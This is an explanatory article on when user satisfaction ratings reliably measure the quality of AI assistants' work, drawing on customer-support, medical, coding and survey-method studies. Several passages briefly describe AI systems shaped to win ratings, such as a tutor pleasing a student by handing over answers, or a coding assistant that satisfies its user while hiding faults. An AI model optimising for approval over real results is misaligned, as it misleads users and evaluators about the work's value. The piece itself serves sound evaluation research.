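Suppose one user ends up with a letter worth 8 out of 10 and would have written a 7 by herself in the same time. Another ends up with a 5 but would have managed only a 1. The first user has the better letter and may well be more satisfied, but the AI improved the second user's letter by four times as much.

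Users never observe how a task would have gone without AI, so they have to imagine it. Practice at the task helps. A person who has written several thousand emails has a fair idea of how long the next one would take her on her own. But practice isn't always enough, since even experienced developers have misjudged whether AI made them faster.

Random assignment evens out users' expectations. If some people get the AI and others don't, it can also supply this missing comparison. A company that records both results and ratings can then check whether the two moved together. Two large studies of customer support did something close to this.

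### Customer support: one case where the two moved together and one where they parted

In both studies, a human agent chats with a customer while an AI suggests replies that the agent can use, edit or ignore. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 agents who handled support for a firm selling business software. The firm gave agents the assistant, which was built on OpenAI's GPT-3, at different times, so the study could compare those who had it with those who didn't have it yet.

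Agents with access resolved 15% more issues per hour. Most of the gain seems to have come from speed, since the share of chats that ended in a resolution rose only slightly. Customers also wrote more positive messages and asked for a supervisor less often, so results and apparent satisfaction improved together. The second condition may have helped, because a customer whose software isn't working can often try the fix while the agent is still in the chat.

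The agreement was not complete. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the quality of the most skilled agents' conversations fell slightly. The tone of a customer's messages is also only indirect evidence of satisfaction. A later study by Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Generative AI in Action*, describes the software firm's average change in service quality as zero. So the evidence does not show that the assistant made customers more satisfied by every measure.

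Ni and colleagues measured both satisfaction and results more directly, in a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 of its newer support agents an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution, while 3,045 others worked without it. The agents handled about 2.56 million chats about issues such as returns and refunds. Customers could rate the service from 1 to 5 when the chat ended, and did so after about 15% of chats. To measure results, Alibaba recorded whether the customer came back with the same issue within three days, which happened after 38% of chats.

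The table shows how access to the assistant affected agents overall, and how it affected the fifths rated lowest and highest before the experiment.

| Effect of access on | All agents | Lowest-rated fifth | Highest-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating (1 to 5) | +0.042 | +0.812 | −0.283 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −0.012 | −0.215 | +0.070 |
| Share of customers returning within three days | No significant change | No significant change | +0.009 |

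Overall, customers were a little more satisfied, but just as many came back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules on what agents could offer had not changed. Customers presumably got much the same refunds as before, with less trouble. Agents identified the issue 8.2% faster, and customers wrote shorter messages and uploaded fewer pictures when agents used the assistant. The higher ratings probably reflect a real saving of time and effort for customers. They are misleading only if taken as evidence that agents were solving more problems, since customers couldn't yet know whether a problem was solved when the chat ended.

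Ratings and repeat contacts did move together among the highest-rated agents, where both got worse. These agents handled several chats at once, and those who used the assistant spent longer in other chats and replied 8.6% more slowly. Ni and colleagues estimate that going from no use of the assistant to using it in every chat would raise the share of customers who returned within ten minutes by 3.5 percentage points, but the share who returned later by only 0.7 points, which was not significant. Ratings may have tracked repeat contacts here because customers can notice slow replies before they rate a chat, unlike problems that appear days later, such as a refund that fails to arrive.

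The analysis may exaggerate both the gain for the bottom fifth of agents and the loss for the top fifth if it didn't fully remove the tendency of unusual ratings to return toward normal. Agents with unusually high ratings one month tend to have lower ones the next, and agents with unusually low ratings tend to improve, with or without an AI. The average effects don't have this problem.

### How patient satisfaction can go with both better and worse health

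Patients can tell whether a doctor listened to them but often can't tell whether they needed the treatment, so medicine shows what happens when users can judge only part of the result. Most of the evidence links higher satisfaction to better results. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* describes a review of 55 studies, 77% of which found that higher satisfaction went with safer or more effective care. In 2010, Glickman and colleagues linked higher satisfaction to lower mortality after a heart attack. *Emergency procedural pathway combined with graded zoning management* (2026) reported that heart-attack patients treated under a new emergency procedure were more often satisfied (87.1% against 65.6%) and more likely to survive. That study is weak evidence because it compared only 62 patients with 64 others and did not assign them at random.

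Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Satisfaction*, found a link in the other direction, using a national survey of 51,946 American adults who had seen a doctor in the previous year. Four of the survey's five satisfaction questions asked how often doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with the patient. The fifth asked for an overall rating of care. Fenton and colleagues compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied, adjusting for age, income, insurance, illness and earlier use of care.

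In the following year, the most satisfied patients had 8.8% higher health spending and 12% higher odds of a hospital stay, although their odds of an emergency visit were somewhat lower. Among the 36,428 patients who were followed for longer, an average of 3.9 years, 3.8% died. The most satisfied had a 26% higher risk of death (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%), which works out to roughly one extra death per hundred patients.

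Both sets of findings can hold if satisfaction has more than one cause. Suppose it rises with the quality of care (Q) and with how readily doctors grant requests for optional tests and drugs (G). Suppose also that good care lowers the risk of death, while unnecessary treatment raises it:

satisfaction = Q + G

risk of death = G − Q

If quality of care (Q) and the granting of requests (G) are independent, the covariance between satisfaction and the risk of death is Var(G) − Var(Q). Satisfied patients will then live longer if quality of care varies more than the granting of requests, and die sooner if it varies less. Someone having a heart attack has little chance to ask for an optional scan, but may get much faster treatment at one hospital than at another. Over a year of ordinary appointments, the granting of requests could matter more.

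The findings could fit together in this way, though that is unproven. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* offers some support. It analysed 10,157 people from the same national survey in 2010 and 2011 and found higher satisfaction among people in better health and among those with higher health spending. Fenton and colleagues also cite earlier research in which patients were more satisfied when doctors agreed to their requests, including requests for services of little or no medical benefit.

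The link with mortality may also have nothing to do with unnecessary treatment. Seriously ill people may depend more on their doctors and so rate them more highly. Fenton and colleagues argue against this explanation because the most satisfied patients reported better physical and mental health on average, and the excess risk grew to 44% when the analysis left out the sickest patients. *Satisfied to Death* (Friedberg, Safran and Schneider, 2012), a letter in reply, suggested several methodological reasons why patients with better experiences might have higher mortality. The dispute is hard to settle because researchers can't randomly assign patients to be satisfied. The safest conclusion is that a high score for listening and explaining doesn't establish that the treatment was right.

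The spending result is also relevant to the third condition. Only 7.7% of the patients had no health insurance, so most did not pay the full price of the care they rated. A patient may be right that an extra scan was worth it to her, because it reassured her and someone else paid for most of it.

The same sketch shows why it matters whether anyone has shaped an AI to win ratings. Doctors whose income depends on patient satisfaction can often raise their ratings more easily by granting requests than by improving care. Fenton and colleagues cite research finding that doctors whose pay was more closely tied to patient satisfaction were more likely to provide optional services, such as advanced imaging for acute low back pain. Their patients may have judged care as well as other patients did, but the same rating meant something different because more of it came from G.

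Developers put similar pressure on an AI when they train it on immediate ratings or release the version that users liked best. This condition is harder to check than the others because it depends on the developer's choices, which users can't observe. Someone who can't get a clear answer from the developer should assume that the condition isn't fully met and rely more on the second condition, because a pleasing manner does little to raise satisfaction when users can easily tell whether the work is good.

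### The conditions in four tasks

The table applies the conditions to a typical user of each kind, who rates the work soon after the session. In the last row, "high" means that an evaluator could choose between two assistants based mostly on satisfaction. "Low" means that an evaluator should use satisfaction only to break ties between assistants that score about equally on a direct measure of the result.

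| Condition | Fixing a failing program | Drafting a routine email | Tax advice | Learning algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the result before rating | Yes, by running it | Sees the email but not the reply | No | No |
| Can judge its quality | Whether it runs, but not every hidden fault | Yes | No | Only partly |
| Bears most benefits and harms | Shares them with the program's other users | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
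| Has learned from similar work | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Knows what would have happened without the AI | Not reliably | Fairly well | No | No |
| AI not shaped to win ratings | Doubtful, but a crash is hard to hide | Doubtful, but little is at stake | Doubtful, and the user can't check | Doubtful, and easy answers please |
| Weight for satisfaction | High for whether it works now, low for hidden faults and time saved | High | Low for accuracy, high for clarity and effort | Close to none for learning |

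A routine email comes closest to meeting every condition. The user knows the recipient, has written many similar emails and can reject a bad draft before it does any harm. The main gap is that she doesn't know how the recipient will take it. That hardly matters for a request to move a meeting, but it matters more for a complaint about a colleague, which isn't a routine email.

With the failing program, the developer is least able to judge hidden faults and how long the repair would have taken without the AI. A developer's satisfaction is good evidence that the error message has gone. It is weaker evidence of whether the fix has created a security hole, which may harm other people instead. A team choosing a coding assistant could therefore trust developers on whether its fixes work and how tiring it is to use, but it should have someone review a sample of the code and should time the work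 separately.

Tax advice fails mainly on the second condition, because most people can't tell whether a deduction is lawful and can't find out by trying it. If the tax authority never questions a return, the advice may have been right, or an error may have gone unnoticed. People may also never learn that they paid too much, and they file too rarely to learn much from experience. They bear most of the cost of a mistake, which gives them a good reason to care about accuracy but doesn't help them assess it. Their ratings can still show which assistant explains things clearly, but an accountant's check of fifty answers would be a better measure of accuracy than ten thousand ratings from people who can't judge it.

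Algebra tutoring fails the first condition because the student wants to be able to solve equations next month, and nobody can see at the end of a session whether she will. She can judge whether an explanation felt clear, but that may not tell her whether she could now do the next problem alone. And since an assistant can please her by giving her the answers, her satisfaction may deserve zero or even negative weight as a measure of learning. A short test without the AI a few weeks later is a far better measure.

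## Choosing a measure of satisfaction

An evaluator who has decided that users can judge the work must still choose how to record their judgement. The evaluator can ask users for a rating, give them a thumbs-up button, have them choose between two answers, watch what they do, or have a language model read the conversation and estimate how they felt. People call all five results "satisfaction", but they come from different sources and are prone to different errors.

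| Measure | What it records | Who supplies it | How it tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating after the session | A judgement of the session or product | Users who answer the survey | Most scores are high, so good and bad work look alike |
| Thumbs up or down | A reaction to one reply | The users who click | They differ from those who don't |
| Choice between two answers | Which answer someone prefers | Users or hired judges | It hides the size of the difference, and both answers may be bad |
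| Behaviour | What the user did next | Every user | The same action can follow success or failure |
| Estimate from the transcript | How the conversation reads | A language model | It misses whatever the user didn't type |

### Rating scales

Companies mostly use two standard questions. For customer satisfaction, they ask "How satisfied were you with [X] today?" on a scale of 1 to 5, and report the share of people who answer 4 or 5. For the Net Promoter Score, they ask how likely people are to recommend the product on a scale of 0 to 10, then subtract the share who answer 0 to 6 from the share who answer 9 or 10. Both calculations lose a lot of information. If 100 users all answer 8, the Net Promoter Score is 0. If they all answer 9, it is 100. If everyone who answered 6 drops to 0, the score stays the same. Reporting how many people gave each answer is safer.

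Satisfaction and willingness to recommend also measure different things. In *Linking User Experience and Business Outcomes*, Werning, Escalona and Hinderks surveyed 146 users of AI chatbots. People who found their chatbot more useful were more satisfied with it (a standardised weight of 0.41) and more willing to recommend it (0.23). Attractiveness independently predicted willingness to recommend (0.31) but not satisfaction. On a scale from −3 to 3, users rated their chatbots 2.11 on average for usefulness but only 0.99 for trust, and trust predicted neither answer once the other ratings were accounted for. A company that wants to know whether users trust its chatbot should therefore ask them directly.

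A bigger problem is that people often give high ratings to poor work. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, 112 people answered nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages. Each used an AI assistant that ran on a Llama language model with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters. People with the smallest model got significantly fewer answers right, while the other two groups did about equally well. Yet the participants, who had not been told which of their answers were right, gave the statement "The AI assistant was good enough to assist me" an average rating of 4.4 out of 5 for the smallest model, 4.1 for the middle one and 4.6 for the largest.

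The programmers in the study by Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues were similarly generous. On a scale where 3 meant "agree" and 4 "strongly agree", they gave the assistant an average of 3.27 for its verdicts and 3.34 for finding the relevant code. The rating for finding code was very slightly higher, although the assistant was much worse at that task.

Ratings may be inflated for several reasons. Werning and colleagues suggest that less experienced users may blame themselves when things go badly. People who dislike an assistant also tend to stop using it, so a survey of current users misses them. Even inflation that affects every product equally can spoil a comparison, because a user who gave last month's version the top score of 5 can't rate a better version any higher.

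### Thumbs, and the users who don't click

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one reply, so it helps a developer find the reply that caused trouble, but adding up the thumbs doesn't show how the whole session went. *Understanding and Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Recommender Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2023) reports ratings from crowd workers who read 200 conversations in which someone asked for film recommendations. The workers' satisfaction with a single reply correlated most strongly with whether the recommendation was relevant (0.61). Their satisfaction with a whole conversation correlated most strongly with whether it aroused interest in a new film (0.62) and whether it completed the task (0.60).

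Most users don't give feedback. In the Alibaba experiment, customers rated only about 15% of chats. If 90% of those ratings were favourable and nothing else were known, the share of all customers who were satisfied could be anywhere from 13.5% (if all the customers who didn't rate were unhappy) to 98.5% (if they were all happy). The realistic range is surely narrower, but collecting more ratings from the same sort of people wouldn't narrow it.

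The people who click may also differ from the rest. Let *s* be the share of users who are satisfied, *u* the share of satisfied users who click and *d* the share of dissatisfied users who click. Then, if everyone who clicks reports honestly,

share of thumbs that point up = *su* / (*su* + (1 − *s*)*d*)

Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, but only 2% of them click, compared with 8% of the dissatisfied. Half the thumbs will point down. If a redesign of the button then leads 4% of satisfied users to click, the share of thumbs that point up rises from 50% to 67%, although nobody is any happier. (These click rates are invented.)

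The best remedy is to pick sessions at random, ask their users directly, and try hard to get answers. The evaluator should also report how many users declined and check whether their sessions differed from the rest.

### Choosing between two answers

Asking users which of two answers they prefer avoids one weakness of rating scales, where a 3 from a strict user may mean the same as a 5 from a generous one. Users also notice small differences more easily when they see the answers side by side.

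Counting which of two answers people choose leaves out how much each choice matters. Suppose 100 people compare two travel plans. Ninety slightly prefer the layout of the first, while ten notice that it would make them miss their flight. The first plan wins 90 to 10. Evaluators should therefore also ask how much better the chosen answer is, and let people say that they would use neither. People usually choose right after reading, so their choices are most informative about things they can judge by reading. Showing real users a second answer also gives them more to read, which changes the session the evaluator wants to measure.

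### Copying, rephrasing, leaving and returning

Evaluators can observe behaviour even when users ignore surveys. Search engines, for example, estimate satisfaction from clicks and time spent on a page. Siro and colleagues point out that these signals are missing when people interact mainly through conversation, so evaluators have to look at what the user types or does next.

How often users copy an answer depends partly on the stakes of the task, so copying is an imperfect measure of satisfaction. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines 249,834 Claude.ai conversations using Clio, an Anthropic tool that has a language model label conversations and releases only grouped results. Users took the output unchanged in 21% of conversations about tasks with no lasting consequences and 13% of those about high-stakes tasks. An assistant's copying rate could therefore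 fall because users brought it more serious work, even if its answers were as good as before. Users may also edit what they copied after they leave the chat.

Users often rephrase a request because the first reply missed the point, but they may just have thought of a better question. Leaving is even harder to interpret, because users may close the window without comment whether they have their answer or have given up. Shao and colleagues could identify users who started over within the same chat (0.8% of conversations with some kind of trouble), but not those who opened a new one.

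Whether a user's return is a good sign depends on the product. Alibaba treated repeat contacts as a sign of failure, whereas a company that sells subscriptions usually hopes its customers will come back. Frequent users aren't necessarily satisfied, either. In the survey by Werning and colleagues, people who used their chatbot more often were somewhat less satisfied with it (a correlation of −0.24). They may have needed it for work, or had more chances to notice its faults.

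### Having a language model estimate satisfaction

A language model can give every conversation a score, including those where the user said nothing about how it went. The simplest method is to show the model a transcript and ask how satisfied the user was, perhaps with a few scored examples. A method called SPUR first has the model work out what to look for. In outline, it works like this:

1. The evaluator collects conversations that already carry a label, satisfied or dissatisfied.
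2. She prompts a language model repeatedly to find patterns that distinguish the two groups and turn them into a rubric. If a dissatisfied user had asked for the same thing three times, for example, the model might add "the user has to repeat a request".
3. She gives the model the rubric and a new conversation, and the model judges whether the user was satisfied.

One advantage of the rubric is that people can read it. If it treats "thank you" as a sign of satisfaction, the evaluator can ask whether that criterion merely picks out polite users. But the rubric is only as good as the labels it is based on. If they come from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, it will reflect the kind of people who click. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* also objects that a yes-or-no verdict is too crude, since satisfaction is often a matter of degree and depends on context.

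*Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* reports a small test of these methods on 112 conversations about programming. The users had not rated whole conversations, so the researchers compared the estimates mainly with scores from students who read the transcripts. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o tended to overestimate satisfaction relative to these scores when asked for a rating directly or given three examples. SPUR's estimates were biased too, possibly because of peculiarities of the data. The test does not show whether the models or the students were closer to what users felt. Both GPT models are also old, and newer ones may do better.

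The same gap affects results that look much stronger. Siro and colleagues predicted satisfaction with whole conversations very well (a correlation of 0.80), but crowd workers supplied both the satisfaction ratings and the judgements of relevance, efficiency and other qualities used to predict them. The study explicitly uses "users" to mean outside assessors as well as actual users. Anyone who plans to rely on such estimates should first compare them with ratings from a random sample of the people who had the conversations, separately for each kind of task.

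### How the wording changes the answer

A satisfaction survey has to ask the right person about the right thing. Imai and colleagues asked users several questions about their sessions, so we can see how much the wording matters. The 184 sessions from the research platform Collaborative Gym used agents running on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash, and university students made the 42 charts with GPT-5.1.

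A simple correlation between interaction cost and satisfaction can't show whether users mind a laborious session when the product is equally good. A longer session may lead to a better product, and the user may like the product enough to forgive the extra work. A partial correlation removes the part that quality can account for. One calculates it here by ranking the sessions by interaction cost, satisfaction and quality, using the quality ranks to predict the other two, and correlating the errors in those predictions. A negative value means that sessions with a higher interaction cost than quality predicted also tended to get lower ratings than it predicted.

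The same number comes from a formula, where *C* is cost, *S* the user's rating and *Q* quality:

r(C,S | Q) = (r_CS − r_CQ × r_SQ) / √((1 − r_CQ²)(1 − r_SQ²))

Satisfaction had a correlation of −0.22 with cost (r_CS) and +0.03 with quality (r_SQ). If the correlation between cost and quality is 0.3 (a value chosen for illustration), the formula gives −0.229/0.954 = −0.24, which matches the published figure. The adjustment makes little difference because satisfaction was almost unrelated to quality.

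| What users rated | Sessions | Correlation with quality | Correlation with cost at equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Collaborative Gym* | | | |
| Satisfaction | 184 | +0.03 | −0.24 |
| Quality of the outcome | 155 | +0.14 | −0.04 |
| Communication | 41 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| *Charts* | | | |
| Speed | 42 | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Effectiveness | 42 | −0.05 | +0.13 |
| Confidence in the result | 42 | 0.00 | +0.41 |

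In the last column, only the figures for satisfaction and confidence are statistically significant. Because those figures come from different tasks, the differences within each group are better evidence that wording matters. The 42 students were more confident after costlier sessions but did not rate them as faster or slower. On Collaborative Gym, satisfaction fell as cost rose, but people's ratings of the outcome hardly changed.

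These differences appeared even though people who gave a high rating on one question usually gave high ratings on others. Ratings of usefulness and confidence, for example, had a correlation of 0.56. A company can therefore reach different conclusions about whether its sessions are too long depending on which question it asks, even if most users answer both questions similarly.

The quality scores also need some care because they came from a language model. Two of the researchers scored 60 of the Collaborative Gym sessions and all 42 charts. Their scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the model's on the sessions and 0.74 on the charts, compared with 0.81 between the two researchers, so the model applied the rubrics much as people would.

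The rubrics may not have captured what users wanted. The model graded each travel plan using only the original request and the final plan. If a traveller mentioned halfway through that she hates museums, the model couldn't credit the plan for leaving them out. The near-zero correlation between satisfaction and quality may partly reflect such gaps, so it is weak evidence that users can't tell a good plan from a bad one.

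### Why signs of trouble are not failure

Corrections, repeated requests and long conversations are easy to detect, but they don't necessarily mean that the work failed. Shao and colleagues defined friction as anything that impedes or slows the user's progress, from a vague request to a false statement by the AI, and found it in 49.7% of conversations. In 42.0% of those, the friction had more than one source, typically because the user left something out and the AI then misread the request. Users tried to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction.

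Users often overcame friction in their conversations with AI. The language model that labelled the conversations called friction productive if it led to clarification, refinement or learning. In about half the conversations with friction, users repaired the problem directly, for instance by correcting the output or supplying missing text. Of these conversations, 61.8% ended productively, which is about three in ten of all conversations with friction. The share was higher when users challenged the AI's reasoning (81.5%) or corrected a factual error (76.8%), while rewording the request worked less well. This doesn't prove that challenging an AI is the better tactic, because users who can spot a factual error probably already know more about the subject.

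These percentages are rough. The researchers refined each set of labelling instructions on ten conversations from a different collection, which raised the model's agreement with them from 56% to 100%. Privacy protections kept them from checking its labels on Claude.ai conversations. "Productive" also describes only the chat, so a conversation about a contract could end productively even if the contract later failed. Still, treating all friction as failure would make sense only if the labels were badly wrong.

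*Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* seems to suggest the opposite. In its sample of 378 conversations, satisfaction fell as conversations got longer and bug fixing took up more of them. Bug fixing made up 11.5% to 15.1% of the work in conversations of two to four turns, and 25.5% in five-turn conversations. It peaked at 71.4% in conversations of 14 turns, though a single conversation with ten repair requests could produce that figure.

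Some of those users were surely struggling with code that didn't work. But a language model produced the satisfaction scores by rating each reply. When the researchers reviewed its scores, they took words such as "no" and "don't", or a complaint about an error, as signs that the previous reply had disappointed the user. A developer who reports four bugs and leaves with a working program could easily get a low score, even if she was pleased with the session. Scoring sessions this way comes close to assuming that repairs mean dissatisfaction, so the scores can't provide much independent evidence that they do.

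Long conversations also have other causes. In the Claude.ai data, conversations averaged 6.5 turns for tasks with no lasting consequences and 12.4 for high-stakes tasks. Difficult or important work may take longer and satisfy people less whichever assistant they use. A fair test would compare short and long attempts at the same task, which neither study does.

An evaluator should also count the AI's questions separately from the user's corrections, and record whether each problem was resolved. Imai and colleagues compared the quarter of sessions with the best balance of quality and cost to the quarter with the worst. Deliberate slowdowns, such as questions or stated assumptions, were about equally common per turn in both groups (0.77 and 0.79). But in the better sessions, the AI asked probing questions in 44% of its turns, compared with 27% in the others, and users made 0.22 corrections per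 session, compared with 0.83. A combined count would miss this difference. Fewer corrections are partly to be expected, because low cost counted towards a good score and shorter sessions leave less room for corrections.

### A short questionnaire

The following questions separately cover the output, the effort, the user's confidence and her willingness to use the result. They are about one finished piece of work, such as the tenant's letter to her landlord.

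| Subject | Question | Answers | When to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | How satisfied are you with how this session went? | 1 to 5 | At the end of the session, before the other questions |
| Effort | How much work did this take you, including checking and correcting? | 1 (very little) to 5 (a great deal) | At the end, and again later if she had to fix something |
| Confidence | How likely is it that the deadline in the letter is correct? | 0% to 100% | At the end, before she can find out |
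| Willingness to use | Would you send this letter as it is? | Yes; after small changes; after large changes; no | At the end, before she acts |
| Output | How well did the letter do what you needed? | 1 to 5, or "I can't tell yet" | Once she has used it and seen what happened |

The overall question comes first because the other questions could influence the answer. A user who has just described how much she had to correct may give the corrections more weight than she otherwise would. The question about effort comes soon after the work because people forget small annoyances. The confidence question should name a specific claim that someone can check. Across many claims that users say they are 90% confident in, about nine in ten should be correct. A much lower share means users trust the assistant too much.

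The evaluator has to ask the output question after the result is known, which may be days or weeks later. If the user can fully judge the work by reading it, as with a birthday message, the evaluator can ask at the end of the session. If most users still answer "I can't tell yet" after using the work, their satisfaction isn't a sound basis for judging its quality, and the evaluator needs to have the work audited.

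Averaging the five answers would hide the cases that most need attention. When users report high effort and high confidence, as the students with laborious chart sessions may have done, it is worth checking whether the work deserves that confidence. When users are willing to use work they think is probably wrong, the evaluator should find out whether little depends on it or they had no time to fix it.

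Asking five questions after every chat would annoy people, and fewer would answer. A company can instead ask them after a random sample of sessions, including ones that users abandoned. If it can ask only one question, the choice should depend on the decision it faces. For instance, to decide whether the assistant asks users too many questions, it should ask about effort, since users may be satisfied overall for other reasons.

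## When users misjudge the speed or quality of the work

A questionnaire records only what the user believes. Users are rarely wrong about some things, such as whether the work was tiring, but they often misjudge how much time an AI saved them and how good the work is. Several studies have measured this error. Most of them examined something close to satisfaction, such as confidence or estimated speed, so their results apply only partly to satisfaction ratings.

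### Developers who felt faster but were slower

The best-known example comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

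The trial measured the change in time due to AI:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Before the tasks, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but it had actually added 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). On these averages, a developer using AI on a task that takes two hours without it would believe she had finished in 1 hour 36 minutes, when it had taken her 2 hours 23 minutes. Outside experts also wrongly expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning researchers 38%.

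Becker and colleagues compared developers' estimates of their speed with the result. They didn't ask for a satisfaction rating, and a developer who is wrong about the time may still be right that she enjoyed the work. But if she gives the assistant five stars because she wrongly thinks it saved her 24 minutes, the rating is based on a mistake.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would be long, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They also reported their times accurately. The 19% figure comes from those reports, and screen recordings gave almost the same result. They went wrong only in comparing work with AI to work without it. That comparison is hard to make from memory, since each developer completed only about 15 tasks, which varied a lot in length. A team that wants to know whether an AI assistant saves time should therefore log the time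 for each task and compare the averages with and without the assistant, instead of asking developers for their overall impression.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers already knew their projects very well. The projects were large, with over a million lines of code on average, and much of what a contributor needed to know was not written down. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and more than half of them said they often had to make major changes to its code. The fifth cause was the misjudgement itself. Developers were free to stop using the AI when it slowed them down, but they thought it was helping.

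Most of this explains why the work was slow, but there is less evidence on why it felt fast. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for replies and checking them, and were idle slightly more often. One developer spent the wait on Twitter. Time like this may feel less like work than writing code does, and so be remembered less well. But the trial didn't test this, and the developers disagreed about whether working with AI took less effort.

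The slowdown itself may no longer occur. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks.

| Experiment | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
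| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include a slowdown. METR also considers the estimates unreliable, mainly because the developers who expected most from AI avoided working without it. A growing number of developers refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

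METR thinks these gaps probably hide some of the benefit, and that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It is therefore changing its study design. The options include running shorter experiments with higher pay, giving everyone the same fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none.

The refusals are strong evidence that these developers prefer to work with AI, but weaker evidence that it makes them faster, because the developers in the first trial also thought AI sped them up.

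### Why easier work may feel faster

People can also overestimate savings on much smaller tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used 24 short tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. One group predicted how much time and effort the tasks would take with and without a chatbot. Another group did the tasks, with some people randomly assigned to use the chatbot. Because different people made the predictions and did the tasks, the study can compare only averages and can't identify which individuals misjudged.

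| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 99 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |
| Effort without AI (1 to 7) | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI (1 to 7) | 1.76 | 1.74 |

People expected the chatbot to save them 56 seconds, but the actual saving was about 8 seconds, which was not statistically significant. On the easier half of the tasks, the chatbot made people 10 seconds slower. They had not allowed for the time spent writing a prompt, which averaged 49 seconds.

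Participants predicted almost exactly how easy the tasks would feel with AI, but expected them to take half as long as they actually took. We would expect this if people judged time by effort, but Yu and colleagues didn't test that explanation directly. A direct test would need to vary how tiring a task is while keeping its length the same.

Using the chatbot didn't correct the error. People who finish a task with AI don't find out how long it would have taken without it. In another of their experiments, some people did two tasks with AI and others did them alone. Those who had used AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for the others, and they were less inclined to agree that such tasks are faster to do alone.

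Yu and colleagues measured expected speed and reported effort, not satisfaction. But their last result gives a reason for caution about treating continued use as a sign that an assistant saves time. People may come back to it because of a mistaken belief that using it has reinforced.

### Health decisions with a chatbot

Misjudging quality can do more harm than misjudging speed, especially when the work is medical advice. The main evidence comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), in which Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine being the patient in situations written by doctors. In one, a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly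 assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the last group used a search engine or went straight to websites they trusted, such as the National Health Service's.

When Bean and colleagues gave the full descriptions to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People working with the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The group without an assigned chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the people working with the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

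| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| People's choice of care, compared with no chatbot | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| People's confidence in that choice, compared with no chatbot | Similar | Similar | Lower |
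| Willingness to recommend chatbots, compared with no chatbot | Higher | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The first two rows show that some of what the models knew never came up in their conversations with users. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the user's first message left out information that the model needed. People were also only slightly better than chance at picking out the models' correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, while 39% of the conditions that people then listed were correct. GPT-4o also gave different advice to two people who described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. The first person could not have known from her conversation that she had received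 the worse advice.

Bean and colleagues asked people about their confidence and willingness to recommend chatbots, but not about their satisfaction. People tended to be more confident when they had chosen the right level of care. However, people who used GPT-4o were worse at naming the condition than those without an assigned chatbot, yet about as confident, so confidence was a poor guide to which source of help was best.

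The GPT-4o group was also more willing to recommend chatbots to friends and family, including for medical questions. The other two groups had also just tried a chatbot and showed no such difference, so trying one alone doesn't explain the result. The GPT-4o group may have found their chatbot clearer or more pleasant to use, which would be a real benefit. But a company would have been wrong to take their recommendations as evidence of better health decisions.

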